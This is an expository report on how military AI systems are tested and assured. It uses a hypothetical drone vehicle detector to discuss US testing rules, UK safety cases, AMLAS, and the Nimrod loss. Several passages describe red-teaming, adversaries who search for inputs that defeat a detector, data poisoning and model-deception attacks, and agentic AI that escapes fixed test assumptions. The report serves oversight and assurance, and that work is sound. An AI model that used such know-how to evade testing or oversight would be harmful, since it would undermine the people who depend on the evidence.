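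The remaining option is redundancy. If two detectors each miss 10% of vehicles and their misses are independent, only 1% of vehicles will be missed by both. But some vehicles are harder to find than others. Suppose that each detector misses 2% of the easy ones, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of the hard ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of vehicles will be missed by both, because the detectors tend to miss the same ones. Experiments with ordinary software have found this kind of overlap in the failures of programs that separate teams wrote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability to some extent, but no agreement on how much.

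Two models trained on the same pictures will probably fail in many of the same cases. Adding a thermal camera to the daylight one should help more, but thermal cameras have their own weaknesses. In the German tests, the share of drones missed rose from 38% to 65% when the drone was about as warm as its background. Testers would have to measure how often both cameras fail together, and if such failures are rare, that would again require a large number of tests.

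Evidence from several of these sources is better than evidence from one, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that even a good track record followed by a long test without failures would not improve confidence dramatically.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that the vehicles in the test are a random sample of those the detector will meet. An enemy who learns what the detector gets wrong breaks this assumption.

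Suppose 1% of all the ways to park, paint and cover a tank would defeat the detector. Testers who try 299 of them at random have only a 5% chance of seeing no failure, so an enemy who does the same with a captured drone has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The enemy can then use it on every tank, and the detector could fail far more often in combat than in a random test, even if the test measured the 1% exactly.

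Defenders use red teams, who play the enemy and deliberately look for failures. The Department of Defense recommends red-teaming in simulation when the government cannot examine a supplier's model directly. A red team can show that a weakness exists with one reproducible example, and can also show how much skill and access an attack takes. But its results do not give a failure rate, because it chooses its attacks to find failures. If 299 randomly sampled trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. That bound does not apply when a red team tries 299 attacks and all fail, because the attacks are not a random sample of what the enemy will try. The result shows only that this team, with the access and time it had, did not find a way in.

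Developers can train the model on the attacks that a red team finds, but the protection may not extend to other attacks. Stein and colleagues tried a similar approach with camouflage, adding altered copies of the training photographs to a detector's training data. Some copies had plain black bars across them, and others had camouflage that an AI image editor had added. In one version, they first tuned the editor on a few real examples of each kind of camouflage. The table gives the detector's average scores when a quarter of its training images were altered.

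| Added to the training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Generated camouflage, editor tuned on real examples | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Generated camouflage helped greatly against foliage and netting, which the image editor could already draw convincingly. The average score fell against multi-spectral covers, which the editor drew badly, but results varied enough between training runs that the drop may be chance. Tuning the editor on 14 image pairs made from real photographs of such covers brought the score back up. An army that wants this protection against a new kind of cover may therefore need pictures of it first, and the enemy has good reason to hide it until fighting starts.

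## How the United States tests AI-enabled military systems

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its AI policy, has published a framework that divides testing into four kinds: the model alone, the human with the system, the integrated system, and operational use. Testing a detector alone on stored photographs cannot show how it will work on a drone, over a radio link, with a busy analyst watching the screen. The four kinds of testing overlap in time, and testers often return to one after finding problems in another.

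### The drone detector in four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What goes in | What testers measure | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | The finished model and labelled images its developers have never seen | Detection rate, false alarms, resistance to deception | Scores for each condition and a list of known limits |
| Human with the system | Trained analysts, the real screen and recorded flights | Vehicles the analysts report, their workload, and whether they notice errors | Changes to the screen, the training and the instructions |
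| Integrated system | The drone, camera, radio link and ground station | Detection on the real hardware, delays, behaviour when a part fails | Faults to fix and a configuration ready for field trials |
| Operational use | An ordinary unit on a realistic mission against soldiers playing the enemy | Whether the unit does its job better and can keep the system running | A report for the official who decides on fielding |

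To test the model alone, testers need images that the developers cannot have used. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, separates a test dataset that developers and testers share from an independent one that testers keep to themselves. The independent set has no images in common with the others. It must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. For the drone, testers might add mist, a vehicle type not on the list, and frames shot through a dirty lens.

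An independent test set loses some of its value with use. If testers fail the detector and explain why, its developers can correct those particular mistakes, and a later pass on the same images is weaker evidence. The Department expects the set to grow over time, which helps if the new images are also kept from the developers.

The manual also lists methods for choosing cases, including combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. Testers can cover every pair of the drone's conditions, such as each vehicle type in each terrain, with 36 of the 144 possible combinations. But they could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as one type of tank under netting in woodland. Testing one image per case can also reveal a failure without showing how common it is.

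Testing the model alone is cheap enough to repeat for every combination, so it offers the best chance of finding a weakness confined to one type of vehicle. In later tests, an alert analyst may spot vehicles the model missed, which can hide the fault. Training involves chance, so even a model retrained on the same images needs testing again.

The second kind of test examines how people use the model's output, which no test of the model alone can show. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles and an analyst working without it finds 80%. If the analyst keeps searching the ground outside the detector's boxes as carefully as before, and the two miss vehicles independently, together they will find 98%. If the analyst stops searching and also wrongly dismisses one correct box in twenty, they will find 85.5%, which is worse than the detector alone.

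The Department of Defense wants testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. It also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. Eye tracking, for example, could show whether the analyst still looks at the parts of the screen without boxes.

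Integration can change the model. To fit it on a drone's small computer, engineers may compress it by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and the compressed model may give different answers. Testers can run the same images through both versions and investigate each disagreement, which is a form of differential testing. They also have to look for timing faults, which can make the display wrong even when the model is right. If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and the boxes reach the screen half a second after the video they belong to, each box will be 10 metres away from its vehicle. That is more than the length of a truck, so the analyst will see empty boxes.

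In operational testing, the Department judges whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system (effectiveness) and whether the unit can operate and maintain the system in the field (suitability). Where relevant, the Department also judges survivability and lethality. For AI, the survivability and lethality tests must include attempts to poison the data, deceive the model and extract information from it.

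A detector that finds every tank may still not help the unit if the guns need four minutes to respond and the tanks are in view for only two, or if the analyst has three other screens to watch. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends revising metrics repeatedly because technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS 2025). It also recommends that test safety policies account for the different risk to human life that uncrewed systems pose compared with crewed ones. Cheaper and more frequent flights would help the drone's testers, who need many separate flights to support even a modest claim.

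### How binding the rules are

Pentagon instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks show practitioners how to meet them, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as its parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). It is binding across the Department, whichever acquisition route a programme takes, and covers highly secret programmes too. If a programme is on the operational test director's oversight list, the director has to approve any exception. But the manual is not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. Since early 2026, a Pentagon board has also been able to waive requirements that do not come from statute.

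Under the manual, tests of the model within the whole system "must include" its interaction with other components and with human operators, and the consequences of its errors, while the list for the model alone begins with "may include". A programme must still plan for an independent dataset, but it could comply with much less testing of the model by itself than the four-part framework suggests. That is reasonable if the whole system is tested thoroughly, but riskier if the programme can make only a few test flights, because those flights will miss the rare combinations that a test on stored images could cover.

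The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory, and the Department of Defense describes it as the testing community's current consensus and expects to revise it. It mainly advises testers to start early, often before a formal acquisition programme exists, because developers refine a learned model continuously and their choices may determine its main weaknesses before anyone writes a test plan. Early testers can also influence how a unit plans to use the system. If an airborne detector proves unreliable at low sun angles, for example, the army might fly it at midday instead of paying for another year of development.

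CSIAC's briefing listed an instruction on developmental testing as forthcoming. A separate guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025), dated September, covers developmental testing of autonomous systems. It lists Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, among the policies testers have to know.

That directive, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, adds an approval process that most AI systems do not need. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary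 for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

The reviewers must establish, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It exempts some defensive weapons from review, such as supervised systems that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

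The drone detector needs no senior review because it is not a weapon and an analyst checks every box. If the army put the same model into a munition that attacks whatever the model labels a tank, the munition would normally need both approvals. The directive therefore regulates how the model is used, and the reviewers would still rely on the ordinary testing system for evidence that it works.

### Systems that the manual leaves out

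Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone detector does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a language model that summarises the drone's footage, even if the analyst relied on the summary more than on the detector's boxes. The developmental guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

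The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 without waiting for those procedures. The programme will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented test practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, such as repeatable behaviour and a known set of inputs, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

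An AI agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. It may also choose data sources and tools that the testers never saw it use. Errors can accumulate over a long task, because the output of each step becomes the input to the next. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error spoils the result.

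Richard and colleagues analysed test methods and did not test a military agent, so their paper has no evidence on how often Agent Network fails. They think testers could still support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as a claim about a limited set of missions, but the Pentagon's promise was broader.

### Accrediting models that read imagery

The closest American equivalent to a certificate covers only AI models that analyse satellite and aerial imagery. In August 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such imagery for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced a pilot programme to accredit these models. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the agency hoped the pilot would give the whole government a common way to judge how far it can trust computer vision in national security work.

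Under the general criterion in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), assessors evaluate "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This is mostly process-based assurance, like the standard for airborne software. For the drone detector, an assessor might ask where the images came from, whether the developers kept the test data separate, and how they looked for failures. Good answers would give a buyer more reason to believe the supplier's scores, but the army would still need its own tests to find out whether the detector works with a different camera or over different ground.

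According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to join a 90-day computer vision accreditation campaign, and firms with accredited models stood to gain a commercial advantage. That advantage gives suppliers a reason to submit to scrutiny, but also a reason to prepare more carefully for the assessment than for the mission. Ninety days is long enough to examine records and test models on stored images, but too short to observe how a model performs as the seasons change.

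The public knows more about the programme's aims than about its results. To judge what an accreditation is worth, a buyer would want to know how many models fail and whether those that pass perform better in service.

### Evidence about the testing system

Published results for particular military AI systems are rare. One exception is Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to find targets in imagery with machine learning. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. These are press figures without a published test design, and Maven has changed since, but the drop in snow shows why a buyer should ask for results by condition. The figures don't cover how well soldiers did with Maven's help, which matters most to a commander.

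The operational test director reports to Congress every year on the programmes under oversight. These reports are the main regular source of public findings on American weapons. The public edition omits some results that the Pentagon restricts, so outsiders often cannot check how well a particular model performed.

Officials and outside reviewers saw the need for new methods before the current rules existed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the Department of the Air Force, quoted a national commission's 2021 conclusion that AI would need "an entirely new type of T&E". The National Academies recommended that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing to lead AI testing, with authority to make changes. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled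 Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a briefing from the operational test director's office, warned that the Pentagon might field systems before it had defined adequate testing for them. The manual followed fourteen months later and reduced that risk for supervised learning.

Whether programme staff can turn all this guidance into a plan is a separate matter. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an invented targeting system through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The system combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on each concern as explicit, partial or absent, depending on whether it gave staff a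 definite duty, document or decision point. For the targeting system they found:

| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplements, outside the core rules |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of provenance, label quality and versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
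| Support and updates | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review point |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that most of the gaps come from the AI rather than from loose software rules. If the targeting system failed, its managers might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised model, because nobody had to keep records connecting these possible causes.

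Testing got the best rating, but only because Lugo and Davis counted CDAO's supplementary guidance. A team that followed only the core documents could still write a test plan suited to ordinary software. Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with required content for data, updates and oversight.

The author with experience in defence acquisition assigned all the ratings alone, and a second rater might have judged differently. The study's list of principal documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which directs programme managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and testers to enable timely detection of changes in the data. The "partial" rating for updates may therefore be slightly harsh, although the manual lets each programme choose its own thresholds. The study assessed written guidance, so an explicit rating means that staff can find out what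 to test, but not necessarily that they have the time, data and people to do it.

### Half the staff for the independent office

The armed services' own test agencies run most operational tests. The operational test director's office approves the test plans of major programmes and analyses the results, and by law the director must report on a major weapon before it can enter full-rate production. This gives Congress a second opinion from someone who does not answer to the service that wants the weapon.

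In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that removing them would help the Pentagon field weapons faster. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be too small to oversee critical programmes properly.

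The Pentagon's case has some merit, since the services already employ testers and two layers of review take time, but the layers do different jobs. A service test agency can run a good trial of the drone detector and still face pressure from its own leaders to describe the result favourably. A reviewer outside the service is there to catch this. Reviewing AI also takes more specialised work than reviewing a truck, because the reviewer has to judge whether the test images differ enough from the training images and whether the trials were independent.

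The director has the same legal duties after the staff cut and still approves exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for programmes under oversight. The director's office issued the manual and now has about half as many people to write the missing procedures for generative AI.

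## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to a claim of safety

A British official who has to accept or reject a system usually works from an assurance case. The case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Because the reasoning is written down, a reader can object to a particular step. That is hard to do with a stack of test reports, because the evaluator may not have recorded the reasoning.

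### The parts of a case

The top claim has to name a property and a use so that it can be checked. "A unit using this version of the detector inside its ODD overlooks no more vehicles than it does now" can be checked, while "the detector is safe" is too vague. The version, the user and the conditions are the claim's context, and the claim does not apply outside them. The top claim rests on subclaims, for example that the model meets its requirements and that analysts use its output properly. Whoever writes the case must also explain why the subclaims would together make the top claim true. If the radio link drops half the detector's boxes, both of these subclaims can hold and the top claim still fails. The lowest level is the evidence, which consists of test results, reviews and records.

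Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, sort doubts about an assurance case by whether they concern the claim, the evidence or the inference from evidence to claim. Suppose a team claims a 90% detection rate for tanks based on a test score. Field reports of missed tanks would cast doubt on the claim itself. Evidence that labellers had marked wrecks as working tanks would cast doubt on the test score. If all the test frames came from 20 flights, the inference would be in doubt, because even an accurate score might not predict performance on other flights.

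Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Other shapes show the strategy for dividing a goal, the context, the assumptions and the justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the London safety consultancy Adelard, has only three main shapes. An argument sits between each claim and whatever supports it, which prompts authors to explain why the support is enough. In its code of practice for munitions, the Ministry of Defence asks suppliers to summarise their software evidence in these terms. A line between two shapes in either notation shows only that the authors think one supports the other, so a tidy diagram can contain a bad argument.

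Teams can save effort by reusing the outline of an earlier argument, known as a pattern. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a set of patterns Adelard wrote for Dstl, covers hazard analysis, the development of safety requirements, and designs in which a safety monitor supervises a learned component. Patterns spread good practice, but they can make it easy to copy an argument into a project that it doesn't fit.

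### What the defence standards require

Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, sets the safety duties that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes into suppliers' contracts. The latest public version of the requirements appears to be Issue 8 (2023), which changed every "should" in the earlier text to "shall". The MOD can still remove clauses that do not apply to a particular contract.

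The supplier must produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. Several other duties are meant to stop the case from becoming one-sided:

- The supplier's engineering work must be capable of detecting counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements.
- The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not bring down the whole argument.
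- Where evidence is missing, the supplier's report must explain why the MOD should operate the system anyway and how to reduce the remaining risk.

Only an accountable person, not the supplier, can judge that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The supplier appoints an auditor to check that it followed its own safety plan. The MOD can also appoint an independent auditor to assess whether the plan was adequate, but a standard for contractors cannot require the MOD to do so.

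The standard covers risk to life, and covers military effectiveness only where a shortfall puts lives at risk. On a plain reading, that includes failing to detect a tank column if soldiers could die as a result. The guidance volume, Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), uses a winch to illustrate the limits of what a supplier can foresee. The winch's maker can foresee trapped hands, but other hazards depend on how the forces use it, so the maker needs the MOD to describe that use. The maker of a vehicle detector depends on the MOD even more, because most of the detector's hazards come from what people do after reading the screen.

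Where machine learning prevents engineers from tracing requirements through to software, the Ministry of Defence requires "alternative arguments". It also notes that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so engineers must analyse each case and decide whether it is counter-evidence, which will often be difficult. The drone's specification tolerates one missed vehicle in ten, so a single missed tank is hardly evidence against the detector, but ten missed tanks in the same wood probably are.

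Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and programmable chips, which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) calls programmable elements. The MOD declared an earlier version obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-056 to provide the guidance instead. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), that guidance "proved elusive", and suppliers kept downloading the old standard, so the MOD decided to bring it back. The MOD's current version is Issue 5, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). The munitions code still applied it in February 2026.

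Issue 5 has six objectives. Suppliers must define safety requirements for the software, preserve their intent as engineers break them down, show that the software meets them, and find and mitigate hazardous behaviour. Their confidence that they have done this must match the software's contribution to the risk. They must also address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour, an objective that matters most for software that keeps learning in service. The drone detector avoids most of that problem because its parameters stay frozen.

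The Ministry of Defence wants the standard to apply to every technology, but concedes that it probably never fully will. Where the standard does not cover a technology, the supplier proposes how to fill the gap, and the project's safety committee has to agree. A supplier of a learned detector therefore knows broadly what it has to show, but must justify the method it chooses to show it.

For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a guidance notice, tells teams to include all the risks of AI in the safety case, along with the uncertainty in any figures given for those risks. The regulator cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the difficulties with low-level requirements unless the system's architecture also limits what the AI can do. The notice lists AMLAS, a method from the University of York, among the guidance for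 teams to consider.

### AMLAS stage by stage

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain the six stages of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) with the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. At each stage, the team does some engineering, keeps the records, and uses them to fill in a GSN pattern. The completed patterns together form a safety case for the learned component.

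In the scoping stage, the team starts from a hazard, such as a car driving through a stop sign, and works out what the detector must do, regardless of the technology it uses. This depends on the rest of the car. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the detector can miss some of them, and the braking distance determines how early it must see the sign. In the example, the detector must find signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that is not there in under 1% of frames, and place signs to within 1.2 metres. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate would still allow 18 false reports a minute, so the software that combines the frames must filter out many of these.

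**Requirements.** The team then turns these needs into measures that developers can train and test against. In the example, the detector must maintain a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This step is risky because one score stands in for three safety requirements, so the team has to show that a detector with that score would meet all three.

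**Data.** AMLAS and JSP 936 call for the same four properties in data, which the MOD took from a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. The ranges of weather, light and damage in the stop-sign example give 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every viable one. The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs not used on British roads, and it adds synthetic ones because few show heavy rain. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore want any safety argument about a model's behaviour to cover the training data, because that data expresses so much of the requirement. They list nine areas in which a team needs confidence.

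In the learning stage, the developers train many candidate models and record why they chose each design and setting. If several candidates pass the internal tests, the developers pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The record lets a reviewer see whether they chose for safety or for something else, such as speed.

In verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data it has never seen, deliberately including difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Paterson and colleagues also use mathematical proof to find how much simulated fog the model can tolerate on each test image. As with red-teaming, the raw score on these tests is not an estimate of the miss rate on ordinary roads.

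The final stage, deployment, covers whether the model still meets its safety requirements once engineers have installed it in the real system. Testing of the complete vehicle falls outside AMLAS, as it would for any other component.

Teams often have to go back a stage, for example to collect more images after a failed verification. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, such as the drone detector. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from their scope. The stop-sign example shows how to build a safety case, but it doesn't show that a case built this way would be right.

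### A short case for the drone detector

The following case is invented, like the detector. It deals with one hazard, troops driving into enemy vehicles on ground an analyst has reported as clear. Suppose analysts working without the detector find 80% of vehicles. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that where AI replaces or assists an existing approach, showing that overall performance is at least equivalent may be enough. The top claim is therefore that, inside the ODD, a unit with the detector finds at least 80% of the listed vehicles.

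| Subclaim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A. If the model finds 90% of vehicles and analysts wrongly dismiss no more than one correct box in twenty, the unit finds at least 85.5% | Calculation: 0.90 × 0.95, with no credit for vehicles that analysts find by themselves |
| B. The training images cover the ODD | Image counts for all 144 combinations of conditions, and an audit of the labels |
| C. The model finds at least 90% of listed vehicles | An independent test on 103 vehicles, each from a separate flight, with five misses |
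| D. Analysts dismiss no more than one correct box in twenty | A trial with ordinary analysts and recorded flights |
| E. The model works on the drone as it did in the test, and warns the analyst outside the ODD | The same images run through both versions, and flights into rain and snow |

The case also rests on an assumption, that the vehicles in the test resemble those on the mission.

Some of these subclaims could be wrong without much harm. Analysts could dismiss one correct box in nine, about twice what subclaim D allows, before the unit's rate fell to 80%. Gaps in the training images would not matter much either if the model still passed an independent test in the conditions those images lacked.

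The argument depends mostly on subclaim C, but the evidence for it is thin in individual conditions. The specification also requires a detection rate of at least 80% in each of six combinations of terrain and light, and the test has only about 17 vehicles for each. With so few vehicles, the results support that minimum only in combinations where the model missed none. The army could fix this with more test flights.

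The assumption is a much bigger problem. Suppose the enemy puts a new kind of net over 30% of its vehicles, and the detector finds only 20% of these and 95% of the rest. The detector then finds 72.5% of all vehicles, and the unit finds 69% because analysts mistakenly dismiss some detections. If analysts searching by eye could still find 80%, the detector has made the unit worse at finding vehicles. The image counts, the test score and the results of the analysts' trial are all still accurate. As with the caged tanks, the vehicles are still inside the ODD, so no warning appears. Although the case has five kinds of evidence, they aren't diverse enough to reveal the problem, because the training images, the test and the trial all came from people who had never seen the net.

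The team could rebuild the case on the claim that analysts search as carefully with the detector as without it. If they do, and they keep reporting what they find, the detector's boxes can only add to what they find themselves. The top claim then holds however many vehicles the model misses, as long as the analysts' own 80% rate holds. Testers can check before fielding whether analysts stay this careful, but they would need a long trial because people tend to relax around an aid that is usually right. The army would also lose some of the benefit it wanted, because one analyst could not watch two screens while still doing as much searching on each.

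### Putting a number on confidence

An official who reads this case might ask how likely the top claim is to be true. Denney, Pai and Habli (2011), in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, proposed estimating this with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain statements through probabilities. The team estimates its confidence in each part of the case, and the network calculates the confidence in the whole.

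Confidence in the top claim depends heavily on how the doubts about its subclaims relate to each other. Suppose the team is 95% sure of each of five subclaims and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or 77%. If the doubts never coincide, it is 75%, and if they all come from one shared assumption, it is 95%. A team that splits the same argument into ten subclaims and assigns 95% to each gets 60% if the doubts are independent, although the detector hasn't changed. A careful team would give the smaller subclaims higher figures, but those figures would mostly be judgement, because nobody has a record of how often enemies have introduced new nets that could be used to estimate the chance that the assumption about nets holds.

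Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed a range of these techniques. They found that the techniques could give implausible results, and that their proponents usually supported them with an example that gave a sensible-looking answer rather than an experiment or a study of past systems. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

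Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment*, show why the question still matters. Suppose an official is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one flight in a million. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt covers a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next flight could then be as high as

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001,

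or about 1%. Nobody believes this worst case about a system that has already flown, but the sum shows that a small doubt about an argument can swamp the tiny failure rate the argument supports.

Goodenough and colleagues prefer to count doubts, so a team would report that it had identified nine and removed seven. This avoids invented probabilities, but it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight and omits doubts that nobody raised. Both probabilities and counts are probably most useful inside a project, where a team can vary them to see which doubt to work on next. They are a poor basis for a pass mark, because a supplier that needs 95% can usually find a way to report it.

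### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked and reached a hot air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

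The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005 by BAE Systems and the MOD's project team, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

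The Nimrod's safety case had an argument, evidence and an outside adviser, but it failed because the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe. The rest of the case depended on that belief, as the drone case did on its assumption, and nobody tested it because it seemed obvious.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the name would not presuppose that the system was safe. He also called for a strong independent regulator and clear personal responsibility. The MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risk to life, but it kept the name "safety case". The current duty to look for counter-evidence is meant to prevent the kind of failure he described,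 though it can't ensure that a complacent team searches thoroughly.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, think the duty-holder system now has a gap. In the Royal Navy, some authorities establish that equipment is safe to operate, and others train people to operate it safely. An autonomous system takes over part of the operator's job, but those who train sailors are not equipped to examine training data, and equipment engineers cannot assess a learned model by their usual methods. Spayne and colleagues propose a separate check that such a system is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still testing the idea through interviews when they wrote the paper.

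### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. For the NASA study *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with the arguments for and against each. Support for these benefits came largely from professional experience, not from controlled comparisons of similar projects with and without a case.

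The main objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead try to show that it is unsafe. On this view, the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did what the method encourages, and better drafting would not have been enough.

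Defenders reply that the Nimrod's case failed because of bad practice, and that practitioners already knew the symptoms. Tim Kelly, the York researcher who did much to develop GSN, had described several in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including cases that teams write after the design is fixed and cases that nobody reads. Defenders can also point out that serious accidents are so rare that a fair trial would need many similar fleets over decades, and that the alternatives, including compliance with detailed standards, have little experimental evidence to support them either.

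The reply about evidence is stronger than the reply about bad practice. If defenders can blame every failure on poor practice, no accident will count against the method. A better test would be whether writing a case helps ordinary teams, under normal commercial pressure, find hazards they would otherwise have missed. Researchers could study that without waiting for crashes, for example by planting flaws in a design and comparing how many each team catches.

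The MOD has no finished standard for machine learning that could replace an assurance case. Officials who accept a learned detector without a written case still rely on an argument that the test resembles the mission, but nobody else can examine that argument. When a project cannot comply because suitable AI standards do not exist, the Military Aviation Authority relies on the safety case, supported by testing, analysis and continued monitoring for counter-evidence.

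## How the UK Ministry of Defence rates risk and approves AI

Under the MOD's JSP 936, every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating. Once a team has written its assurance case, the rating determines who decides whether the project goes ahead, with higher ratings needing a more senior approver. Reliability is one of the MOD's five ethical principles for AI, alongside human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and bias and harm mitigation, so a detector that misses tanks poses an ethical risk as well as a technical one. The rating does not replace the safety case, and the risk owner must still accept any remaining risk to life.

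### From rating to approval

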